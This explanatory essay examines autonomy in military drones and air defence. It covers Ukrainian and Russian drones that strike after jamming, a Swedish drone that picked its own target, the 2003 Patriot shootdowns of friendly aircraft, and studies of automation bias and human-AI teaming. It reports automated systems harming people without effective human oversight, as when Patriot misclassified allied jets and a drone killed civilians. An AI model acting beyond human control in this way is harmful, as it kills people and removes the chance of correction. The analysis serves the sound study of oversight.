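Lost-link rules have mattered most in Ukraine, where jamming often cuts off a small attack drone before its operator can guide it onto the target. Some crews have responded by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable that trails behind it, which jamming cannot block. Others let software complete the attack.

One such product is Skynode S, a small onboard computer with guidance software from the Swiss-American company Auterion. The Decoder describes how a drone carrying it can attack a tank the operator marked earlier, even after the drone is jammed. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, reported that every drone hit its target in the first deployments, compared with 20 to 40 percent of manually flown drones that lost their link. He did not expect the rate to stay so high. The figures come from the seller, and a hit rate does not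 show whether the operator marked the right vehicle.

In this use, the person chooses the target and the software takes over the steering. The software steers only for a short time, but it has to recognise the same tank from a new angle, and nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the tank. The drones can also identify targets visually, so people could delegate much more to the same hardware.

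The equipment is no longer experimental. DroneLife (2025) reported that in September 2025 Auterion was shipping more than 33,000 Skynode units to Ukraine, all of which could be upgraded for coordinated swarms. Deliveries of another 50,000 drones, called Shrikes, began in July 2026, according to *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). These delivery figures do not show how often the software finishes an attack without its operator.

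Operators apparently delegated more in a Russian attack that summer, choosing where the drone went but leaving software to choose what it hit. The small winged drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had directed it towards a specific place. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators who examined this wreck and others believe Russia lets software pick the final target.

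*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia computer in the wreckage with its object-recognition code unencrypted and readable. Such code can provide unusually direct evidence of which objects the drone looked for, but weaker evidence of what went wrong in the last seconds. According to Tu.no, the drone was heading for a petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. A navigation failure could have caused the crash even if the software had selected the target its programmers intended. Either way, sending the drone to a place in a city did nothing to protect the people there.

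### Sweden: a strike inside limits that people had set

In September 2026, news sites reported that a Swedish drone had chosen and struck a target by itself. The reports were about a demonstration the previous January on a snow-covered test range at Karlskoga. The drone was ALMA, a loitering munition (a weapon that can circle while it searches). Nordic Defence Sector describes it as a concept that the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors presented that January. The company Scaleout supplied the software.

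In the strike described in InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), people defined the mission and its parameters, and one of them pressed a button to start it. The drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew straight to it and dropped an explosive. A pilot stood by throughout but did not intervene. According to the headline of Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), the drone also relied on a map that people had drawn.

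Scaleout published its own technical account, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), in February. The drone carried a camera and a small Nvidia computer, and its software looked for missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. The engineering vehicle presumably stood in for one of these. The software estimated the distance to a vehicle by comparing its apparent size in the picture with the known size of that type. An estimate from a single picture could be off by up to 5 percent. The software averaged the estimates from many pictures, giving more weight to those with higher confidence, and located the target to within one or two metres.

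It then ranked everything it had found by a weighted score based on the type of vehicle, the number of sightings and the confidence of the identification. This is a policy in Miller's sense, with the same hidden tradeoffs. Suppose the score were the value of the type multiplied by the confidence, with launchers worth 5 and radar vehicles worth 3. A possible launcher at 50 percent confidence would score 2.5, while a radar vehicle at 80 percent would score 2.4. The drone would attack the possible launcher, even though that identification was less certain. A separate minimum confidence for any attack would prevent this.

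If the drone lost sight of its target, it flew to the last known position and kept looking. The software stored the time of the last sighting, which matters because the position goes out of date quickly. After 40 seconds, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second could be 400 metres away in any direction, and another vehicle of the same type might be nearer to the last known position. An order for such a drone should therefore state how long it may pursue something it can no longer see.

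The drone also logged sightings in a record that it shared with the ground station and could share with other drones. It sent updates immediately when it had a link and otherwise stored them to send later, so headquarters' information would be incomplete until they arrived. This arrangement suits reconnaissance reports, provided that the time of each sighting is displayed as prominently as its location.

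The Swedish drone had more authority than a Skynode drone that follows a marked tank, because it searched for, identified, ranked, selected and attacked its targets. People chose the range, map, vehicle types, ranking criteria and starting time, and because the test range was closed, they could also make sure that nobody was near the targets. It was not the first such weapon. InternetUA notes that Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars whose positions nobody knew at launch.

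The demonstration is weaker evidence of how the drone would behave without a link. Scaleout's account opens with a drone that has no network connection, and all the computing did take place on board. But InternetUA reports that the drone stayed linked throughout the exercise. The drone did not need help on this occasion, but if the software had picked the wrong vehicle, the standby pilot could presumably have taken over, which would not be possible if enemy jamming had cut the link.

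### Limits set beforehand, or approval at the time

In May 2026, Annett and Giordano proposed Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), which treats the commander's authority as a permanent property of the software instead of a series of separate decisions. The less people interact with a system while it operates, the more detailed and precise its built-in guidance has to be.

They express this with an idea from signal processing, in their article in Breaking Defense. A sound consists of low and high frequencies, and an equaliser can strengthen some and weaken others. Annett and Giordano describe a machine's behaviour in the same way, as a spectrum A(*f*). Low frequencies stand for things that seldom change, such as the commander's intent, and high frequencies for quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function W(*f*) sets how strongly each part counts, and applying it gives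 the behaviour that results, S(*f*). In the simplest reading:

S(*f*) = W(*f*) × A(*f*)

At the bridge, "watch the crossing" could keep its full weight while the aircraft's tendency to follow every passing vehicle gets less. The weights could also change with the context, the machine's confidence and the risk.

But how fast a behaviour changes has little to do with whether it is acceptable. A fast swerve away from a missile is welcome, while a slow drift over the village is forbidden. As with Miller's policies, anything the commander wants to rule out still needs a separate constraint. In their diagram, influence also shifts from supervision to autonomous response as conditions become more changeable, but commanders may want more supervision when something unplanned happens, such as refugees appearing on the bridge.

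The objection to last-minute approval does not depend on the equation, and a lost link strengthens it, because a person with no link cannot approve anything. Once jammed, the Skynode drone has only the instructions it left with, so some limits have to be set beforehand.

The argument for live approval is that a person can see things the commander did not foresee when writing the order. A commander who orders a machine to "strike vehicles on the far bank until 04:00" may not know that refugees will be there. A soldier who saw them in the image would know to hold fire, even without a rule about refugees. A rule against strikes near civilians would help only if the software could reliably recognise civilians at night and from above. Limits on place and time are more dependable because they require only a map position and a clock, but they would not protect civilians who are inside the permitted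 area at the permitted time.

Live approval can also fail, because an operator who has seen the software be right many times may approve a strike without looking. Still, live approval and built-in limits are less opposed than Annett and Giordano suggest when they call human approval of every strike "as obvious as it is wrong". A commander can set limits in advance on where the aircraft flies, what it searches for and when its permissions end, and a person can still decide on each strike when there is time to ask. Corbett's drone shows that an aircraft without an unbroken link can fly back to request approval. For targets that will be gone in four minutes, the commander has to choose before launch between losing some of them and letting the software strike without a person checking.

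## How much to trust the machine

A soldier who sleeps because her aircraft is watching the bridge is relying on a machine, and so is a commander who lets software strike without a person checking. Either may be right to, depending on how well the machine does that task in that place and weather, and on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Trust, misuse and disuse

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that another person or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. The soldier needs to trust her aircraft because she cannot watch the bridge herself and a tank that crosses unreported could kill her.

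Misuse means relying on automation that does not deserve it. Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who followed a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead.

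Someone with calibrated trust relies on a machine about as much as its performance in the current conditions warrants. Lee and See argue that trust should differ between functions and change from moment to moment as conditions do. The soldier may have good reason to trust her aircraft to stay in the air all night, less reason to trust it to tell a tank from a combine harvester, and hardly any to trust it to do so in fog. If she averages these into a single level of trust, she will check the flying too often and the identifications too seldom.

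### How a clear order helps

The person instructing an autonomous aircraft can learn how far to trust it only if she can tell when it has failed. Suppose she tells it to "keep an eye on the river" and finds in the morning that an armoured car has crossed the bridge unreported. The aircraft may have failed, or it may have done what she ordered. She could tell which if she had specified in the order what counts as success.

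Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, lists the questions that a supervisor can then ask, which are whether the subordinate received the order, understood its terms as the supervisor did, and was capable of the task. If the approved plan was to report tracked vehicles that reached the near bank, and the armoured car had wheels, the recognition software worked correctly. The soldier should change the order and trust the software as much as before. If a tracked vehicle crossed in clear view and the software did not report it, she should trust the software less. If the order never arrived, the fault is in the radio link, and the night's events are not evidence of how well the software recognises vehicles.

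Miller compares delegation to a contract in which the supervisor will not blame a subordinate who stays within the instructions. The comparison is limited, as he acknowledges, because every short order also relies on unstated assumptions. The aircraft that circled low stayed within its instructions but failed the soldier by revealing the company's interest in the bridge.

### The same software on two roads

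Even software with a known error rate can deserve very different amounts of trust in different places. Suppose a recogniser detects 90 percent of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of other vehicles. It watches two roads, each used by 1,000 vehicles. On the road near the border, 200 of the vehicles are hostile, and on the road further back, only 20 are.

| | 20 hostile vehicles | 200 hostile vehicles |
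|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles flagged | 18 | 180 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 49 | 40 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 18 of 67 (27%) | 180 of 220 (82%) |
| Hostile share of vehicles not flagged | 2 of 933 (0.2%) | 20 of 780 (2.6%) |

The software performs equally well on both roads. On the quieter road, however, there are 980 harmless vehicles for it to get wrong, and 5 percent of 980 is more than all the hostile vehicles put together. If *p* is the hostile share of the traffic, the share of alerts that are right is:

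0.9*p* ÷ (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

Alerts are more often right than wrong only when *p* is above about 5 percent. A soldier who learned to trust alerts near the border would trust them too much if she kept the same habits on the quieter road. Alerts are more reliable near the border, but an unflagged vehicle there is about twelve times as likely to be hostile as one on the quieter road, as the last row of the table shows.

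How reliable an alert needs to be depends on the action taken in response. A 27 percent chance of a hostile vehicle justifies spending 15 seconds looking at the picture, but falls far short of justifying firing. A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. On the quieter road, requiring a second sensor with the same error rates to agree would raise the share of correct alerts from 27 to about 87 percent, though it would also raise the number of missed hostile vehicles from two to about four. If fog or camouflage misleads both sensors in the same way, most of this benefit disappears.

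### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system encountered far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft in 30 days, and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. Software that mistook one in 5,000 of those flights for a missile would have raised about eight false alarms, nearly as many as the real ones.

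Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The board judged eight of the system's nine engagements against ballistic missiles successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's rules allowed it to fire at such a missile in self-defence. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament (2004) lists several contributory factors, including wide classification criteria and the failure of the Tornado's IFF, the equipment that answers a radio challenge to identify an aircraft as friendly. FlightGlobal reports that the operators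 were newly trained and that vital parts of their communications equipment had not yet reached the Gulf. The battery had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before, but that did not show that the software could tell an aircraft from an anti-radiation missile. The crew had less than a minute to decide according to FlightGlobal, and less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*.

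The psychologist John Hawley led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns. His first-hand account ten years later, *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), explains how the second shootdown followed from a precaution against repeating the first. Commanders wanted another look at each target before anything fired, so units left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby.

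Radar interference then produced a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, and he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. Because they were, his order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and guided the interceptor into it.

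### What the Army had taught its crews

Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Hawley reports that software upgrades did not fully correct the problem and that operators' training did not cover it. Crews learned a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's own board of inquiry criticised the rote drills used in training. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had also cut operators' training and put less experienced people in the crews.

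Hawley had warned about automatic mode in 1992, so he had a stake in showing that he was right, but the Defense Science Board agreed with him on this point. It found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and that both suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also identified two other failures. The IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the batteries lacked a shared picture of the air around them. Even a more sceptical crew would have had little to check the software against, with no working IFF, a weak link to headquarters and a few seconds to decide.

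After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the units from firing on their own authority, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that similar restrictions still applied in 2017. The Army accepted that the system can be wrong, added oversight to firing decisions, and began training operators on cases like those of 2003 and on how to question a classification. But it did not lengthen training much and still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode.

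### An experiment in nine countries

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine it through incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and military air defences, and warn that it can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious errors. We can learn from accidents how such errors happen, but not how common they are, because nobody investigates the cases where the advice was right.

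*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured automation bias in about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden.

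In most rounds, participants then received advice and could keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In a control condition, participants got no advice and could not switch.

How often people switched after AI advice depended on their AI background, which Horowitz and Kahn define as a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who know a little about AI and think they understand it, but do not yet recognise its limits. Skill at the task also mattered. People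 who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores.

A switch could correct a mistake, because the advice was often right. The curve shows how much the AI influenced people, which is only part of automation bias. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background also chose better when to switch. In this group, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of introducing one rose with AI background from around 50 to nearly 70 percent.

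### Stated trust and actual reliance

Asking people how much they trust a machine measures their attitude, which may differ from how they act. Lee and See point out that an operator can trust an automatic function and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or the effort outweighs the benefit. Conversely, a soldier with ten aircraft may distrust their alerts but follow them because she has no time to check. *Trust Us*, a paper on how to define trust in AI, adds that people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive before deciding to rely on something. The soldier might trust her aircraft equally on two nights, but inspect every picture herself on the night when the mortars are ready to fire.

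In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were at most 25 years old and had attended university. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated trust in AI averaged 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among the survey respondents. These similar scores did not reveal how differently the two groups acted on the AI's advice. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on its advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey respondents.

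Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not mislead anybody. For the rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI. The cadets also had more opportunities to be misled. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only someone who was right to begin with, and during practice the cadets were right 77 percent of the time, against 52 percent for the public.

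The evidence on disuse is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of the same rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. But the number of rounds in the analysis suggests that these figures include people who had no reason to change their first answer because it already agreed with the AI.

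Military training could plausibly explain the cadets' lower rate of misuse, but the comparison does not separate it from other differences between the groups. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before ChatGPT had become familiar. The cadets were volunteers who identified aircraft on a screen, without an enemy, a commander or sleep deprivation. AI background did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice in this comparison, which gives little support to the idea that general knowledge of AI protects people. Kahn and colleagues also cite surveys by Paul Lushenko in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but took a conservative view of its proper use, though these answers still need to be tested against behaviour.

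DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which developed software for dogfights, also tried to measure how much pilots trusted it. Researchers put sensors in the cockpit of a jet trainer and recorded the pilot's physiological responses while the software chose the manoeuvres. They were also interested in where the pilot looked, because a pilot who keeps checking the manoeuvre instead of working on another task presumably does not yet trust the software. These signs are indirect, since hard turns raise a pilot's heart rate whoever is flying, and a pilot may stop checking because the other task has become too demanding.

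### Why a good record may not carry over

Suppose the aircraft has watched the bridge for twenty nights without a false alarm, and no armour has come. The soldier has learned that it can stay up all night and seldom raises false alarms, but she still doesn't know whether it would recognise a tank. Driving one of the company's own armoured vehicles over the bridge on a foggy night would test that better than another twenty quiet nights.

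If software has identified 300 tanks without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. (The rule of thumb for error-free trials is to divide three by the number of trials.) That calculation assumes that the next tank will resemble the first 300, and it won't if the enemy has hung nets or metal cages on it.

Patriot shows how poorly experience in one setting can transfer to another. According to Hawley, its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There were few friendly objects there to mistake for a target, and the danger of a nuclear strike justified almost any risk of error. The Army applied the same logic in lower airspace full of allied aircraft. It then took Patriot's results in 1991 as a reason to trust automatic mode in general, despite reports of near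 misses with friendly aircraft even then.

An update changes the machine but not its name or appearance. Suppose a company tests its recogniser on 100 tanks, 80 in the open and 20 under trees. The old version finds 74 in the open and 16 under trees, or 90 in all. The new one finds 79 in the open and 14 under trees, or 93 in all. The company can truthfully advertise an improvement, but a soldier watching a wood is now less protected, because detection under trees has fallen from 80 to 70 percent.

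After 2003 the Army developed a major Patriot software update, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. Hawley's laboratory took part in the operational test and found that crews in the test still shot down friendly aircraft far too often. The crews had not met their training objectives, so the new software may still have been an improvement. But the update also made the operators' job harder, and the Army's evaluators concluded that it demanded more of them than the existing training standard prepared them for. A system's record applies only to a particular combination of software and crew, so an update can invalidate it even if every change to the code is an improvement.

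A unit can recover part of the old record by running stored video through both versions and reviewing the cases where their results differ. This works well for recognition but less well for flying, because stored video doesn't show what an aircraft would have filmed if it had turned left instead of right.

Lee and See argue that trust in a machine can rest on its past performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). This suggests that knowing how a machine works can also help soldiers judge how much to trust it. A soldier who knows that the software looks for hot engines can predict that it will miss a tank that has been parked for hours, even if it has never missed one before.

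### Showing confidence and reasons

Software can attach a confidence level to each alert to show the soldier how far to trust it. These levels are useful only if they are accurate, so about 80 of every 100 alerts marked "80 percent" should be right. On the two roads, alerts were right 82 percent of the time near the border and 27 percent of the time further back. Software calibrated near the border and then moved further back would give confidence levels that were far too high, unless somebody updated its estimate of what share of vehicles were hostile.

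People also have to take into account how well a system has been tested. The cadets switched answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The comparable members of the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of better calibration. The cadets reacted sensibly to what they had been told, but the label had no bearing on whether the advice was right, because the researchers had decided that at random. A real unit should therefore ask for test results from conditions like its own, not just an assurance that testing took place.

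Having the machine explain its reasoning is a more disputed remedy. James Ryseff, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, argues in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024) that explanations can do harm. He writes that in repeated experiments, they made people more likely to defer to AI without making their joint decisions more accurate. Someone who cannot work out the answer independently can tell only that the software seems to have been thorough. Mercado and colleagues found that people decided better when they saw more of a planner's reasoning, but their participants had outside information that the planner lacked. Explanations therefore seem most useful to people who have some independent knowledge to check them against.

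### Training on failures

Reliable machines make it hard to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has never seen a system fail has little reason to look for failure. The Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", and Hawley likewise wants trainees to face difficult cases that teach them when to trust the system and when to look more closely.

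Training that exposes soldiers to the software's errors can make them trust it too little. If the software is wrong in half the exercises but in only one real case out of a hundred, soldiers may learn to reject good advice. Instructors can reduce this risk by counting both following bad advice and rejecting good advice as errors, and by telling trainees how the mix of cases differs from what they should expect in the field.

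A simulator can repeat a failure cheaply and safely, even one that would destroy a real aircraft. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are the hardest to simulate. Designers can program only the failures they have thought of. In his experience, Patriot crews still had trouble in tests when events departed from the script.

Live exercises expose soldiers to some failures that nobody planned. Ryseff wants the armed forces to include prototypes in them early, with safety limits, so that soldiers learn a machine's strengths and weaknesses as they would a colleague's. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an American research institute for air power, makes a similar case for uncrewed wingmen, arguing that pilots may not fully trust the aircraft unless they take part in development from early on (Losey,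 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). Neither offers measurements, and familiarity alone could just as easily produce misuse. Exercises will improve how well soldiers calibrate their trust only if somebody compares what they relied on the machine for with what it got right. The results last only as long as the soldiers stay with the machine and its software stays the same.

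Until a unit has such results, it can give the machine less authority. Hawley argues that crews should build trust step by step, from experience of each kind of situation. After an update, for example, a recogniser could wake the soldier but not direct any weapon, and gain a wider role as its new record grows. Keeping the launchers on standby in 2003 was a restriction of this kind, and a five-word order lifted it. Before anyone lifts such a restriction, the display should show what will happen next, such as "launcher two will fire at once".

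## Where the comparison with a teammate fails

Ryseff advises soldiers to get to know a machine as they would a colleague. That advice and the official phrase "human-machine teaming" are both based on the assumption that it is useful to compare a machine to a teammate. Whether the comparison is useful depends on what human teammates do for one another and how much of that a machine can do.

### What a team requires

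The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report mainly about military operations, bases its requirements on decades of research on human teams. Members of a team share a goal, have distinct roles and depend on one another's work. They know each other's roles well enough to anticipate what a colleague will do or need next. In studies of military teams in training, the most successful ones also communicated in ways that helped one another and started extra tasks when needed.

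Under these requirements, a soldier can depend on a map and a gun without being in a team with them. According to the committee, people who each report separately to a superior officer and receive separate orders are not a team either. Cummings and Mitchell's simulation had the same arrangement, with four aircraft waiting for one operator's attention.

Recent military systems meet each requirement partly at best:

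| Requirement | Nearest example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | The Swedish drone ranked targets by values that people had set | Any record of why those targets mattered to the operation |
| Knowledge of roles | The dispatcher at Fort Campbell picked robots with suitable cameras | The jobs of the commander and the crew |
| Mutual predictability | An F-22 pilot can expect an MQ-20 on patrol to stay in its area | Any prediction by the aircraft of what the pilot will do |
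| Unasked help | Lockheed Martin's software offers new plans when a drone has a fuel problem | Help with problems that nobody programmed it to detect |

A teammate who shares a goal notices when a task has stopped serving it, but an aircraft can fly "Airfield Denial" faultlessly without detecting that the airfield is still open. Teammates also have to be able to predict each other. A human wingman who hears strain in the leader's voice knows to stop asking questions. DARPA's researchers recorded a pilot's physiological responses and gaze to study trust, but the accounts of these systems describe no software that uses such signals to determine when not to interrupt the pilot.

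Helping without being asked is the hardest requirement because it depends on the other three. A sentry who sees his partner falling asleep can take the next watch early because he knows what his partner should be doing, sees that he isn't doing it, and understands why it matters. The aircraft over the bridge would have to monitor the soldier as well as the bridge to do something similar. A designer could add an alarm that sounds if the soldier hasn't touched the screen for an hour, but each such rule covers only a case that somebody foresaw.

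### The case against the word "teammate"

The choice between tool and teammate is almost as old as interactive computing. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces it to two pioneers, J.C.R. Licklider, who imagined the computer as a colleague, and Douglas Engelbart, who wanted it to extend what people could do.

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass of Stanford University argued in 2007 that robots would fail as teammates. Without humanlike mental models and a sense of self, robots might prove untrustworthy, and people would reject them. *What's the Best Role for a Robot?*, which Groom wrote a year later, explains that people in danger trust a teammate only if they are confident that they share a goal. They gain this confidence by talking, as each person infers what the other means and checks whether they agree. Groom wrote that no robot had come close to doing this. She gives the example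 of a robot that is supposed to avoid danger but enters a burning building and stays until it is destroyed. Its human teammates are likely to feel betrayed, because they expected it to protect itself as a person would.

Part of this argument is out of date, because language models can now discuss a goal at length. But a fluent conversation does not show that the aircraft will act on what the soldier and the model discussed. The model's replies may match her understanding of "armour" while the plan it has written covers only tracked vehicles. Conversation can therefore give people the confidence that Groom thought they would lack, even without the shared goal that should justify it.

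The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the teammate metaphor leads designers to copy people and neglect what computers do better. A designer who pictures the bridge aircraft as a sentry might give it a voice and have it report what it sees. One who pictures it as an instrument might have it plot every vehicle from the past twenty nights on one map, which no sentry could do from memory. Shneiderman prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person remains in control. He also expects the promise of a perfect teammate to disappoint people.

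The National Academies committee defends the word "teammate", but it proposes a measure that could test this last point. The over-promise rate is the share of relevant situations in which a system falls short of what people expected. Suppose a company uses its aircraft in 50 situations. Soldiers who expect it to mention a pontoon bridge or a suspicious lorry, as a teammate would, might be disappointed in 15 of them, or 30 percent. If they expect only reports of tracked vehicles on the road bridge, the aircraft might fall short in 2, or 4 percent, with the same software. A seller could cut the rate to zero by promising nothing, so a buyer also needs to measure how much the machine does.

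Research on "human-AI teams" supports the comparison with a teammate less than its volume suggests. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 papers and found that the most common arrangement was one person with one AI. In 18 studies, the person's role was to accept or reject a recommendation. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) reports their finding that nearly half of this literature concerns an "assistant" that acts only when its user starts the exchange. Hughes and Habli searched for the phrase "human-AI team", so they will have missed some military work that uses other terms. Even so, an experiment in which someone accepts or rejects a label for a picture is little guide to flying with an armed wingman.

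Pairing a person with a machine also does not guarantee a better result. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites a finding that human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. It also cites critics who say that the language of collaboration hides the people behind the machine. For example, describing one commander at Fort Campbell as "teaming" with a hundred robots would leave out the crew that kept the robots running.

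### The case for it

Despite its title, *There is No “AI” in Teams* (Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues, 2021) argues that an AI can be a team member. They reject Groom and Nass's argument as circular, saying it defines teammates as human and then concludes that machines cannot qualify. This is a fair answer to anyone who says only people can form teams, but it does not undermine Groom's list of requirements, which a machine could in principle meet or fail.

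They also answer three more specific objections. They address the worry that people will mistake machines for humans by saying that an AI should identify itself as an AI and state its limits clearly. They dispute the claim that machines cannot trust, arguing that software can estimate how reliable a colleague is without having feelings about him, and that it can be vulnerable in a practical sense if it cannot finish its work without someone else's contribution. They answer the charge of inflexibility by saying that a teammate has to be flexible only within its task.

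But Carter-Browne and colleagues define a team strictly. It needs at least three members, two of them human, and an AI that only responds to commands is a shared resource. To belong to the team, an AI must have its own view of the team's goals and be able to share it, for example by telling rescuers that they are searching the less promising area. The definition therefore excludes a swarm with a single operator. It would also exclude an F-22 pilot with one uncrewed wingman. A two-seat F-15EX with the same wingman would at least have enough members, although the wingman would be no different. Whether a group qualifies as a team depends heavily on how one counts its members, which is a reason not to base a design on that classification.

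The National Academies committee concedes that AI in 2022 fell "substantially short" of what an effective teammate needs. It defends the word "teammate" as a standard to build towards, and argues that machines need more coordination with people as they become more capable. Team members do not need equal authority, so a person can still be in charge, and they do not all have to work in the same way. After an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, people, dogs and drones all took part in the response, and the drones did not have to search as dogs do. This partly answers Shneiderman, because a designer who starts from what each member contributes does not need to copy a person.

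In 2004 Gary Klein and colleagues set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". The phrase describes how a machine should behave but leaves open what the machine is. According to *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, other researchers reduced this to three requirements: people must be able to observe, predict and direct the machine. These requirements are useful, but a well-designed crane also meets them, so meeting them is not enough to make a machine a teammate.

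Shneiderman and the committee both want people to stay in charge of machines they can understand. They disagree mainly about whether "teammate", a standard machines have not met, inspires designers or misleads users, and it could do both. The word may be a reasonable heading for a list of research goals, but a soldier's manual should describe what the machine does now.

### Dogs and their handlers

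The committee also points out that armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals, so a member of a military team need not be human. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, builds on this idea by proposing that soldiers think of themselves as "handlers" of autonomous systems, like the people who work with combat assault dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind, but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. The comparison also shows how training changes the meaning of an order. A hunting retriever told to fetch something runs straight at it, while a guide dog first makes sure that its owner is safe.

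Wood concludes from this that future handlers should join developers in training the software, see the mistakes it makes and try to trick it into making more. After a mission, they should help technicians find out what went wrong, and they should have a say in any retraining. This goes well beyond the usual practice of delivering a finished product with a course on how to use it.

The comparison has limits, some of which Wood sets out himself. A dog's mistake affects one place, but a fault in networked software can appear in every aircraft at once. The warning signs also differ, because dogs go wrong through fear or frenzy and software through programming errors, jamming or bad training data. A handler may see fear in a dog's posture, but recognition software that has mistaken a tank for a lorry gives no outward sign unless somebody has designed one. Wood also acknowledges that familiarity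 does not lead directly to accurate prediction, and that handlers need some technical knowledge.

A software update can change a recogniser's weaknesses overnight, while a dog's habits do not change that quickly. A handler also usually knows one animal well, but a swarm commander cannot know a hundred robots that well. The model therefore suits a bomb-disposal robot or a single wingman much better than a swarm.

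### Attachment to machines

People who work closely with a dog grow fond of it, and some soldiers have become attached to robots. Wood cites two stories from a 2009 article about bomb-disposal soldiers. One soldier, with tears in his eyes, brought a damaged robot to the repair shop and asked for "Scooby-Doo" to be put back together. Another ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover a disabled robot.

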